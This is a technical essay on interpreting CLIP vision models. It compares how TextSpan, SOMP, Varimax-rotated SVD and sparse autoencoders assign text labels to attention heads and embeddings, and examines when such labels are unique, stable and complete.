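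The ranking rule can change which texts are selected. In the worked example, the sum of absolute values is 6 for $a$, 6 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, so $a$ and $b$ tie under SOMP, while TextSpan ranks $a$ above $b$ (4.50 against 3.06). If SOMP breaks the tie in favour of $b$, it selects $b$ and then $c$, while TextSpan selects $a$ and $c$.

The rules also treat a head's average output differently. Adding the constant $(0,2)$ to all four outputs leaves TextSpan's ranking unchanged, but it raises the SOMP score of $c$ to 8, ahead of $b$ at 7.2 and $a$ at 6. SOMP favours texts that match the head's whole output, including the constant part, while TextSpan favours texts that match the part that varies. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can give the same head different labels.

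### How small differences decide a label

TextSpan never revisits a pick, so an early choice can leave a short list explaining less variance than it could. Suppose a head's outputs have a variance of 1 along each of two axes, snow and forest, and 0.01 along a third. Snow and forests often occur together, so the first two axes have a correlation of 0.8. The pool has one text for each of these two axes and a combined text, $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$. TextSpan picks the combined text first because it scores 1.30 and the other two score 1.00. Whichever text it picks next, the pair explains 78% of the variance, whereas the two simple texts together would have explained 99.5%.

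When sentences are near-duplicates, which ones TextSpan picks depends even more on chance. The published labels for head 8 of layer 22 describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, and nothing suggests that the head responds more strongly to these than to the other 21 letters. When Basile and colleagues ran TextSpan again with the same model and pool, they got the same five sentences with the first two swapped. For head 11 of layer 21, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "Geo-locations", the two runs shared only three sentences.

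| Rank | Gandelsman and colleagues | Basile and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo captured in the Arizona desert | Picture taken in Cyprus |
| 2 | Picture taken in Alberta, Canada | Picture taken in Ontario, Canada |
| 3 | Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil |
| 4 | Picture taken in Cyprus | Photo captured in the Arizona desert |
| 5 | Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea | Picture captured in the Scottish highlands |

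The labels in the second run were still places, but Ontario replaced Alberta and Scotland replaced Seoul, most likely because the sample of images was different. These are only two heads, and both have unusually uniform lists. On a mixed list, where each label is the only one of its kind, a similar replacement could change the head's apparent role.

Even texts with clearly different meanings can be hard to tell apart by their dot products with images. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, had CLIP choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three synthetic datasets, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet linear classifiers predicted each object's colour with at least 99% accuracy from the text embeddings and at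 least 95% from the image embeddings.

The two captions therefore have distinct embeddings, but the distinction hardly affects how they match images. TextSpan ranks texts only by their dot products with vectors computed from images, so it may be equally unable to choose between such captions. (The experiment used whole image embeddings, and a single head could behave differently.)

TextSpan's score includes the squared length of a text's projection, so length can also determine which of two near-duplicates it picks. In the worked example, a text with a cosine of 0.95 to $a$ would explain 82% of the variance, compared with 90% for $a$. If its projection were 5% longer than $a$, TextSpan would still pick it, because it would score 4.53 and $a$ would score 4.50. Projected lengths differ even among texts whose full embeddings have the same length, because different amounts of each embedding lie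 in the head's space.

*Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) describes an alternative, orthogonal least squares, which picks the entry that leaves the smallest residual. For TextSpan, this would mean dividing each score by the squared length of the cleared text. TextSpan would then pick $a$, but it would lose its useful preference for texts that lie mostly inside the head's space.

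Finally, variance ignores sign. If a head's output separates bright photographs from dark ones, the dot products for "a bright photo" may be nearly the negatives of those for "a dark photo", so the two texts get nearly the same score. TextSpan returns whichever scores slightly higher. In the worked example, the label $a$ covers the outputs $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$ equally, although the head moves the embedding away from $a$ in the first case and towards it in the second. A published label therefore identifies an axis but doesn't show which end most images lie towards. Showing images from both ends would help readers see this. The selection method of Gentile and colleagues avoids the problem for the vector it is given, because it ranks texts by signed correlation, with a bonus for resembling the texts already chosen.

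### When a short decomposition is unique

Signal-processing researchers have worked out conditions under which a vector has only one short decomposition. The best-known condition uses mutual coherence, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents as a simple measure of how well a dictionary suits sparse recovery. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two entries:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}\frac{|\langle r_i, r_j\rangle|}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|} .$$

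Suppose a weighted sum of dictionary entries reproduces a vector exactly. According to a theorem by Elad, which *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data* applies to the search for short lists of predictive genes, the sum is the shortest possible if it has fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

entries. No other sum of the same length exists either. For $k$ entries, the condition becomes $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$. As Herzet and colleagues explain, it also guarantees that Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP), the version of SOMP for a single vector, finds the right entries. They proved that a coherence below $1/k$ is enough if each weight is more than twice the next one, and that no guarantee based on coherence alone can go beyond $1/k$.

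| Texts in the decomposition | Coherence must be below | If each weight is more than twice the next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| 15 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| 60 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

A regular tetrahedron shows what can go wrong at the limit. The four directions $v_1,\dots,v_4$ from its centre to its corners have a cosine of $-1/3$ with one another, so their coherence is exactly the limit for two entries. They also sum to zero, which means that

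$$v_1 + v_2 = -v_3 - v_4 .$$

The same vector thus has two decompositions of length two with no entry in common.

Real sentences are far from these limits. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) embedded the ten class names of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in the template "This is a photo of a …" and compared them with 1,850 ImageNet labels in the same template. The average cosine was around 0.75, even though most of the labels were unrelated to the class, compared with around 0.25 between a class name and its own images. Coherence is the maximum over all pairs, so it is at least as high as the average between texts. At 0.75, the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for fewer than 1.17 texts, which means one text.

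The shared template raises the similarity, but TextSpan's pool also repeats templates, such as "A photo with the letter …" and "Picture taken in …".

Centring the embeddings lowers the average cosine but leaves near-duplicates close together. If two texts have a cosine of 0.95 in a pool where the average is 0.75, centring reduces it to about $(0.95-0.75)/(1-0.75) = 0.80$, and the guarantee still covers only one text. Pruning also helps little, because two concepts just under the cosine limit of 0.9 that Bhalla and colleagues set for their vocabulary would again limit the guarantee to one word.

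Better sentences could not solve the problem, since a space with few dimensions has no room for thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. By a standard result called the Welch bound, $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions have a coherence of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}} .$$

Among 3,498 texts in a head's 64 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two must be at least 0.124. Even a pool that reached this minimum would guarantee uniqueness for at most four texts, and Gandelsman and colleagues print five labels for each head.

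Failing the condition does not prove that a second decomposition exists. The guarantee covers every possible vector, and Herzet and colleagues note that such guarantees usually understate how well the algorithms perform on average. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* gives a much weaker condition for exact sums. If every set of $n$ entries in an $n$-dimensional dictionary is linearly independent, a decomposition with fewer than $(n+1)/2$ entries is unique. In a head's 64 dimensions, this would guarantee uniqueness for up to 32 texts.

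A head also supplies thousands of output vectors, not just one. If these outputs spanned exactly a five-dimensional space and five texts lay exactly in it, other texts would lie there only by coincidence. But these exact results do little to rule out other lists of texts in practice, because a head's outputs are never an exact sum of five texts. "Letter V" and "letter F" can be linearly independent and still so close that exchanging them adds only a small error. Similar sentences like these produce many other lists that approximate the outputs almost as well.

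### Five texts compared with one principal component

If several lists fit about equally well, it is useful to know whether different procedures at least find the same theme. Basile and colleagues tested this on the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. They ran TextSpan on each head's full outputs and OMP on the head's first principal component alone. Both algorithms chose five sentences from the original ChatGPT pool. The agreement score is

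$$Z = \frac{|\,\text{sim}(\text{TS},\text{OMP}_1)-\mu\,|}{\sigma},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets of sentences and $\mu$, which here has nothing to do with coherence, is the average similarity between TextSpan's sentences and the whole pool. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, specifies that $\sigma$ is the corresponding standard deviation.

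The letters head scored almost 5, and its two lists were extremely similar. For head 8 of layer 20, labelled "Scenery", the agreement was weak, and the lists differed substantially despite sharing some general themes. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all of some heads' specialised meaning, while other heads' roles span several components.

They repeated the comparison with the second principal component. The scores ranged from 0.00 to 3.73, and 37 of the 64 were below 1. For the letters head, OMP selected texts about the letters G and J, but also "Photo taken in Monument Valley", "Enchanting fantasy world" and "A labyrinth". For an animal head in layer 23, it selected texts about a wolf and an ant, but also about a capacitor, a spiky texture and a spirograph-like shape. The clear themes in TextSpan's lists therefore do not hold equally well for every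 direction in which a head varies.

Several features of the score make it hard to interpret:

- It uses an absolute value, so two lists that are less similar than average also get a positive score.
- The formula leaves open how to compute one cosine from two sets of five sentences. If it averages over many pairs while $\sigma$ describes single sentences, a score of 2 does not have its usual statistical meaning.
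- The baseline is the average sentence in the pool. Two lists about places would beat it even if they had no place in common, so a high score supports a shared theme and not particular sentences.
- OMP uses all five sentences to approximate one direction, so those after the first correct the remaining error, whereas TextSpan's later sentences may describe other directions. Two lists could differ for this reason alone.

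The locations head also shows that the score can be low even when people would say the lists agree. For its second component, OMP chose sentences about Hungary, Californian vineyards, an Australian rainforest and the Canadian Rockies, plus a "serene woodland refuge". TextSpan's five sentences were all about places, yet the score was only 1.47. A likely explanation is that the pool has so many place sentences that TextSpan's list already resembles the average entry. Scoring the lists of different heads against one another would give a better baseline.

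### How much one component covers

Similar lists may cover little of a head's output. Basile and colleagues ran 80,000 ImageNet training images through five large vision transformers, including the CLIP models of OpenAI and OpenCLIP, and measured how each head's output varied. The first principal component explained around 50% of a head's variance in the early layers but only around 10% in the late ones. If the variance were spread evenly over 64 dimensions, each would explain 1.6%, so 10% is still a sizeable share for one direction.

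The figure also limits how much of a head's variance a short list of labels can explain. No later component explains more than the first, so if the first explains 10%, the first five together explain at most 50%, and no five texts can explain more. The five published labels of a typical late head therefore leave at least half of its variance unexplained, even if their theme fits the head well.

Basile and colleagues also compared two estimates of each head's dimensionality. One is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The other, TwoNN, estimates the number of independent variables from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, and also works when the points lie on a curved surface. The two estimates were similar in the early layers. In later layers, the number of principal components kept rising, while the TwoNN estimate peaked and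 then fell.

The outputs of late heads thus seem to lie on curved surfaces that span more straight directions than they have independent variables. A circle, for example, has one variable, the angle, but spans two straight directions. Describing a property that varies along such a curve may take several texts, none of which names the property alone. This would be one reason for long lists of near-duplicates, but the experiment did not test this.

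The gap is far larger for the MLP blocks. In the last layer of OpenCLIP's model, 474 principal components were needed to explain 99% of the MLP block's variance, while the TwoNN estimate of its dimension was about 18. The block's text labels mixed unrelated subjects, such as prairie grouse and "A photo of an adult".

### Whether the directions persist across datasets

A head's leading directions might reflect the ImageNet photographs used to find them as much as the head itself. To test this, Basile and colleagues computed the principal components of each head's outputs on 13 other datasets, including satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, sketches and random noise, and compared them with those from ImageNet.

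Their measure pairs the components one by one. It finds the ImageNet component $u_i$ and the other dataset's component $v_j$ with the highest cosine, sets this pair aside and repeats the search among the rest. Each cosine is multiplied by the weights $w$ and $w'$ of the two components, for example their singular values, which indicate how strongly the outputs vary along them. If $s_r$ is the weighted cosine of the $r$-th pair, and the weights in the denominator are in descending order, the similarity is

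$$\text{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r s_r^2}{\sum_r (w_r w'_r)^2}} .$$

Heads in the first layers were almost identical across datasets. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each dataset. Head 7 of layer 22, whose texts concern seasons, was similar on datasets with scenery, most clearly on the satellite images. Head 11 of the same layer, which responds to shades of grey, differed strongly between ImageNet's colour photographs and greyscale sketches of the same classes. Head 10 of layer 23, labelled "Counting", stood out on two datasets of digits. Head 1 of that layer stood out on both digit datasets and on random noise, which Basile and colleagues took as a sign that it is less specific.

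The roles of specialised heads have been described as remarkably stable, but the evidence is strongest for the early heads, which researchers seldom label because they have little direct effect on the image embedding. Few of the labelled late heads were stable. A correlation of 0.97 between models was reported for how similar the datasets are to ImageNet, but that similarity is averaged over all heads, so the correlation does not show that individual heads keep their roles.

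The measure can also understate stability, because the score can fall when components rotate within an unchanged subspace. If a head varies equally in all directions of a plane, its principal components are arbitrary, and a second dataset may yield a pair rotated by 45°. Every cosine between the two pairs then has an absolute value of 0.71, so the similarity is 0.71 even though both pairs span the same plane. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, but the formula uses the highest signed cosine. Two sets of components that are identical except for opposite signs would therefore score close to zero unless the software aligned the signs first.

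A high score is good evidence that the same directions carry most of the variation on both datasets. But even if the directions matched perfectly, TextSpan could still choose a text about Alberta on one dataset and a text about Ontario on the other. The same direction might also separate winter from summer in landscape photographs but pale from colourful signs in a traffic dataset, and the score would not reflect the difference. The result is evidence that some heads have stable subspaces, but their labels still need to be checked on each kind of image.

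One way to use this kind of stability is to score a whole group of words instead of picking individual ones. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) does this for models that generate text, using the vectors that represent words at the model's output. To find colour heads, for example, it restricts the dictionary to colour words and ranks heads by how much of their variance SOMP can explain with those words. This score depends mostly on the span of the group, so it matters little whether SOMP picks "crimson" or "scarlet" first.

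They then reversed the sign of the eight highest-ranked heads' outputs in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images. Its captions contained 27% as many colour words as before, while caption quality stayed at 96% of its original level. Reversing eight random heads instead raised the number of colour words to about 109% of the original. The heads belonged to the language part of the model, so the result does not carry over directly to CLIP's image encoder. But it shows that a label for a group of words can predict behaviour without a unique list of texts.

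## Testing for preferred directions and measuring what a fixed vocabulary misses

Two lists of texts that span the same subspace fit the embeddings equally well, so measures of fit can't show which list is better. If image embeddings gather along particular directions within the subspace, that might be a reason to prefer texts that point in those directions. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's image embeddings have such preferred directions and asked how much of an embedding a fixed list of words must miss. They studied whole embeddings, so their results apply to single heads only indirectly.

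### Rotational invariance

A distribution of points is rotationally invariant if it stays the same after any rotation about the origin, meaning that its density $f$ satisfies $f(x) = f(xR)$ for every rotation matrix $R$. A normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance in every direction is one example. If embeddings were distributed this way, any set of perpendicular axes would describe them equally well.

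A cloud can also fail the definition just because it is stretched, like an ellipse. Zhao and colleagues did not want to count stretching as structure, so they used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the embedding matrix as $A = UDV^\top$. Each row of $U$ belongs to an image and each column to a direction. The columns of $U$ all have the same length, since $D$ absorbs the stretching. The test then has four steps:

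1. Keep $k$ columns of $U$, leaving out the first, which mostly reflects the average embedding.
2. Compute a statistic that measures how strongly the rows favour certain directions.
3. Rotate every row by its own random rotation, compute the statistic again, and repeat this many times.
4. Take the share of rotated copies that score at least as high as the original. This is the p-value.

Rotating each row separately scatters the rows in all directions but keeps their lengths. A few unusually long rows cannot produce a significant result by themselves, because the rotated copies contain rows of the same length. Rotating all rows together would turn the whole cloud and leave its clusters intact.

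One of the two statistics is the average absolute kurtosis of the columns. For a variable $X$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\text{kurtosis}(X) = \frac{\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^4]}{(\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^2])^2} - 3 .$$

It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive when most values lie close to the mean and a few lie far away, as one would expect for a direction that responds to butterflies. Kurtosis depends on the axes the SVD happens to return. The other statistic avoids this by searching over all rotations for the highest value of the Varimax objective,

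$$v(U,R) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(UR)_{i\ell}^4 - \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(UR)_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

The term in brackets is the variance of the squared coordinates on one axis. It is large when some images have large coordinates on that axis and the rest have coordinates near zero.

Suppose a quarter of the images lie at each of the points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. On each axis, half of the squared coordinates are 1 and half are 0, so $v = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. After a 45° rotation, every squared coordinate is 0.5 and $v = 0$. If the images were spread evenly around a circle, $v$ would be 0.25 at every angle. Rotating each row separately turns the four clusters into such a circle. With thousands of images, the original would therefore score 0.5 and nearly all the copies would score close to 0.25.

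### Results on photographs and on noise

For ImageNet's validation images, both statistics lay well outside the range of the rotated copies. Zhao and colleagues show this in histograms but give no p-value. They name the model used in this test as ViT-L/14 in the main text but as ViT-B/32 in the appendix. A plot for ViT-B/32 also shows the structure directly, with images lying along streaks that radiate from the origin.

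Two kinds of noise served as controls. Random vectors that never passed through CLIP gave p-values of 0.55 for kurtosis and 0.60 for Varimax, and CLIP embeddings of 10,000 random-pixel images gave 0.62 and 0.81. All four are far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not find structure in every set of vectors.

For the random-pixel images, p-values rose as Zhao and colleagues included more columns of $U$. They expected this because extra columns add noise and make structure harder to detect. But data with no structure should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of columns. A steady rise suggests that the leading directions of these embeddings have some weak structure.

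The noise controls also do not show where the structure in the ImageNet embeddings comes from. The validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, so almost any reasonable image encoder would produce clusters. Running the same test on an untrained CLIP, or on raw pixels, would show how much of the structure is due to training.

Rejecting rotational invariance shows that some axes describe the embeddings better than others. Streaks, clusters and curved surfaces could each cause a rejection. The test uses no text, so labeling the directions differently would not change its result.

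### When Varimax finds the right axes

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Varimax identifies the true concept directions. They model the embeddings as $A = ZY^\top$, where the columns of $Y$ are perpendicular concept directions and each row of $Z$ contains the amounts of $k$ concepts in one image. The theorem assumes that:

- the rows of $Z$ are independent draws from the same distribution;
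- within each row, the amounts of the $k$ concepts are independent of one another;
- each amount has heavier tails than a normal distribution (a kurtosis above 3 if one does not subtract the 3).

The expected Varimax objective is then highest at the true axes and nowhere else, apart from their order and signs. The proof compares the true axes with any other set. If $O$ is the rotation between the two, and concept $j$ has variance $\sigma_j^2$ and fourth moment $\eta_j$, the expected objective is proportional to

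$$\sum_{\ell,j}\left(\eta_j - 3\sigma_j^4\right)O_{j\ell}^4 \;+\; 2\sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_j \sigma_j^2 O_{j\ell}^2\Big)^2 .$$

For normally distributed amounts with equal variances, the first sum is zero and the second is the same for every rotation, so the sums can't distinguish the true axes from any others. Heavy tails make the factor $\eta_j - 3\sigma_j^4$ positive, so the first sum grows as each column of $O$ concentrates on a single entry, which happens when the two sets of axes coincide.

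Rare objects easily meet the tail condition. A concept that is present in a share $p$ of the images and absent from the rest has a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$.

| Share of images with the concept | Kurtosis (normal = 3) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 998 |
| 1% | 98 |
| 10% | 8.1 |
| 21% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

Attributes that divide the images more evenly, such as indoors and outdoors, do not meet the theorem's condition. One of the paper's examples of rotation-sensitive data, a mixture of two normal clusters centred at 1 and −1 on one axis, also fails it, with a kurtosis of 2.5 along that axis. The test can therefore detect structure that the theorem does not cover.

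Independence is a more serious problem because concepts co-occur in photographs, as snow does with skis and deer with forests. For one direction found with Varimax, the best-matching sentences include "Close-up of butterfly feeding on a flower". The theme is coherent but combines two objects that often appear together, and the method cannot show whether CLIP represents them separately. On Waterbirds, where birds and backgrounds are correlated by design, Zhao and colleagues found some directions that mainly concern the bird and others that mainly concern the background. Correlated concepts can therefore still have largely separate directions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this when concepts aren't independent.

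The model also requires perpendicular directions, so it allows at most 768 concepts in ViT-L/14. It implies that the rotation is often unnecessary, because when the amounts are independent and the directions perpendicular, ordinary principal components already recover every concept whose variance differs clearly from the others'. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that an unrotated SVD direction mixed furniture with animals, so either many concepts have nearly equal variances or real embeddings don't fit the model.

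Zhao and colleagues named each direction with the sentences that had the highest projections onto it, chosen from the class descriptions that Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had collected from ChatGPT. This step depends on the text pool as much as TextSpan does. Zhao and colleagues' main visual comparison with the unrotated SVD covers two directions, one selected by hand and one drawn at random from 50.

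### A lower bound on the reconstruction error

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a fixed vocabulary can make some error unavoidable. Let the columns of $C^*$ be the true concept directions, so that $A = Z^*C^{*\top}$, and let the columns of $C_W$ be the vocabulary's text embeddings. Suppose even the best weighted sums of texts miss the true directions by at least $\delta$:

$$\min_P \|C_WP - C^*\|_F \ge \delta .$$

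Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Whatever weights one then gives the texts, the error in the embeddings is at least

$$\min_Z \|A - ZC_W^\top\|_F \ge \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta ,$$

where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values of $Z^*$. It measures how strongly the images vary in the combination of concepts that varies least.

For example, suppose two concepts have the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the vocabulary contains texts with the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.8,0.6)$. The vocabulary reproduces the first concept exactly, but its best approximation of the second is off by 0.6, so $\delta = 0.6$. If the images have the embeddings $(2,0,0)$, $(-2,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$, then $\sigma_k(Z^*) = \sqrt2$ and the bound is 0.85. The actual error is also 0.85, because the vocabulary's reconstructions of the last two images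 are each off by 0.6.

Now add a third text, $(0,0.6,-0.8)$. The missing direction becomes a weighted sum of two texts,

$$(0,1,0) = 0.8\,(0,0.8,0.6) + 0.6\,(0,0.6,-0.8),$$

and both $\delta$ and the bound drop to zero. The vocabulary still has no text for this concept.

This limits what the theorem can explain about SpLiCE, which Zhao and colleagues use as their example of a fixed vocabulary. SpLiCE's 15,000 words almost certainly span all 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32's embedding, so $\delta$ is zero and the theorem does not imply any error. Requiring positive weights does not change this. SpLiCE subtracts the average word vector, so the centred vectors sum to zero and the negative of any one of them is the sum of the others. SpLiCE's error comes from using only a few words per image. Missing vocabulary still matters, because the method then needs several words for a concept that one word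 could have named.

The bound is more relevant to short lists for attention heads, since five sentences cannot span a head's roughly 64 dimensions.

### The comparison with SpLiCE and SVD

On ImageNet's validation images, the Varimax method reached a much higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE with a comparable number of concepts. This held for both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. The advantage owes nothing to the rotation, which cancels when one rebuilds the embeddings:

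$$(UDR)(VR)^\top = UDRR^\top V^\top = UDV^\top .$$

The method therefore reconstructs embeddings exactly as well as an SVD with the same number of directions, and no other set of $k$ directions can fit the scaled embedding matrix better in squared error. It has two advantages over SpLiCE, because its directions are fitted to images and its weights can have either sign. However, SpLiCE can use different words for each image, which is an advantage over using the same $k$ directions for all of them. SpLiCE still did worse, which shows how poorly a few words match the directions in which images vary.

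However, 50 directions are not enough for every task. On Waterbirds, zero-shot accuracy was 84.8% with the original ViT-B/32 embeddings and 85.5% with embeddings rebuilt from 50 directions. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs with 182 classes, rebuilding the embeddings this way lowered accuracy from 6.2% to 3.8%. Accuracy rose to 18.8% when Zhao and colleagues also removed the directions they had linked to camera locations. Some directions thus affect predictions as their descriptions suggest, but the part of the embeddings outside the 50 directions contained information about animal species.

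### Dictionaries learned from embeddings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from data. Its encoder assigns each embedding a few positive weights, and its decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary vectors using those weights. Training adjusts both so that the sums lie close to the original embeddings. SpLiCE uses the same kind of sum, but an SAE's dictionary vectors can point in any direction. Kamiya and colleagues note that naming these vectors is a separate task.

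Dhimoïla and colleagues trained SAEs on a million image and text embeddings from each of six models, with about 20 active entries per embedding. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained theirs on one collection of captioned images and tested them on ImageNet.

| Study | Model | Active entries | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
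| Dhimoïla and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 20 | 86% |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20 | 79% |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | OpenCLIP (two sizes) | 20 | 75–76% |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 64 | 83% |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 256 | 99% |

The figures from the two studies may not be comparable. Dhimoïla and colleagues report a mean squared error and an explained share that add up to 1 for every model. With embeddings of length 1, this would happen if they measured the error against the full squared length, including the average embedding. Standardised data would give the same pattern without affecting comparability. If the data weren't standardised and the averages account for about half of the squared length, as the similarities that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP suggest, the 86% would correspond to about 72% of the variation around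 the averages. In the other study, 95% of the 6,144 weights are reportedly zero in the 64-entry setting, which would leave about 300 active entries.

Even a dictionary that misses the true directions can explain part of the variance, because the encoder has thousands of directions to choose from. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial 768-dimensional data generated from a known dictionary. One SAE with about 12,000 entries recovered almost none of the true directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18, but still explained 40% of the variance with 60 active entries. A score of 83% should therefore be compared with a baseline of around 40% rather than zero.

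None of these studies compared the SAEs with a word dictionary, so they don't show how much more variance a learned dictionary explains. But SAEs capture most of the embedding with only 20 entries, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that a dictionary fitted to images came much closer to the original embeddings than words did.

The worse dictionary can even have the better geometric fit. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) treat text-based and learned dictionaries as sets of directions whose positive combinations form a cone. They tested whether SAE entries could rebuild the directions of human-labelled concepts. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the trained SAE's cone captured 1% of the squared length of these directions, and a random SAE's captured 91%. But the trained SAE's activations predicted 76% of the variance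 in the labelled concepts' activations, and the random one's predicted 20%. Random directions probably cover more because they spread over the whole space, while trained ones gather where the data lie. The experiments did not include CLIP, but they show why a dictionary needs tests of what its entries respond to.

### How much learned dictionaries change between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random values. Researchers measure how similar the dictionaries are by pairing their entries and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs.

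Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. The average similarity between runs was only 0.16 across all 4,096 entries, but it was 0.92 for the top 512 entries of each run, which carried about 99% of the total weight. The frequently used entries included "red" and "two women". The rarely used ones included "yaks" and "valentines day hearts", which are also meaningful concepts, so an entry that doesn't reappear in another run may just be rare.

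Choi and colleagues compared six types of SAE with their own method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Averaged over four models, the similarity between dictionaries from different runs was 0.84 for ConSDL and about 0.71 for the SAEs. For the penultimate layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16, the largest ConSDL dictionary had a similarity of 0.78 between runs, but the weights it gave the same inputs had a correlation of only 0.66, so an image's explanation can change more between runs than the dictionary does.

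In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90). Agreement is only useful evidence, however, if the runs could have disagreed. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported a similarity of about 0.5 for ordinary SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and proposed a more stable method that keeps dictionary entries close to the data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that all runs of this method began with the same dictionary. They measured the remaining distance between two runs on DINOv2, where 0 means identical dictionaries:

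| Method | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal SAE | Shared | 0.243 |
| Ordinary SAE | Shared | 0.068 |

Given the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one, so the shared start explains the archetypal SAE's apparent advantage in stability. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish dictionaries that merely agree at the end from dictionaries that converge from different starting points. Only convergence is evidence that the data determine the result. The perfect stability of a text dictionary is not such evidence, because every run uses the same list of words.

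They also found that a shared average inflates the similarity between dictionary entries. In DINOv2, the cluster centres used as starting entries had an average cosine of 0.30 before centring and about 0 afterwards. The shared average could also have raised the 0.92 for SigLIP2 if the most heavily used entries partly encode the average embedding.

A dictionary that is stable at one size may divide concepts differently at another. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, a small ConSDL dictionary had one entry for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six entries matched that one, and they responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Neither dictionary is wrong, so even when repeated training runs produce similar dictionaries, this does not establish that CLIP has a fixed number of concepts.

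### Possible explanations of the residual

**Noise.** CLIP gives the same image the same embedding every time, so the residual contains no measurement error, but it could still be variation unrelated to anything a person would describe. The loss of accuracy on iWildCam is evidence against this for the part outside the 50 SVD directions. For the residual of short word lists, the evidence against it is that SpLiCE regained accuracy on ImageNet when it used more words.

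*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) split the text embeddings of phrases such as "not a cat" into a part explained by the concept and a residual. It compared the residuals with 1,000 random directions per concept and also exchanged them between concepts. The residuals differed from random directions, and exchanging them destroyed their alignment with the images, so they carried information about the particular concept. A more direct test of image embeddings could likewise exchange the residuals of two images and check whether the correct captions become harder to find, which would not happen if the residuals were noise.

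**Concepts without words in the pool.** Larger pools fit better, as Gentile and colleagues found with ConceptNet, but some of that gain comes from searching more candidates. Learned dictionaries offer better evidence of missing concepts. ConSDL had separate entries for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, while one SAE had a single entry for beer bottles. A vocabulary of one- and two-word phrases may lack a close match for such details, even if a full sentence could describe them.

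It is unclear how many learned entries have names. Zaigrajew and colleagues validated just over 120 named concepts, although their smallest dictionary had 4,096 entries. Strict matching criteria may partly explain the low number. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP whose embeddings are sparse from the start, and reports that the strongest words, drawn from a vocabulary of 98,619, agreed with the strongest images for most features. But that model's training may have made its features easier to name. The matches can also be loose. For the "British" feature, the images showed currency, buildings and food, while the words were mostly names of cities.

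**Misaligned image and text spaces.** Some of an image embedding may lie in directions that texts hardly use. Dhimoïla and colleagues added a training term that encourages matching images and captions to activate the same entries. The resulting dictionary had many shared entries and a few strong ones that responded only to images or only to text. Some image-only entries reflected properties such as poor cropping. Removing the single-modality entries nearly closed the modality gap, and retrieval hardly changed in five of the six models. The loss was clearly larger in the sixth, CLIP's ViT-B/32.

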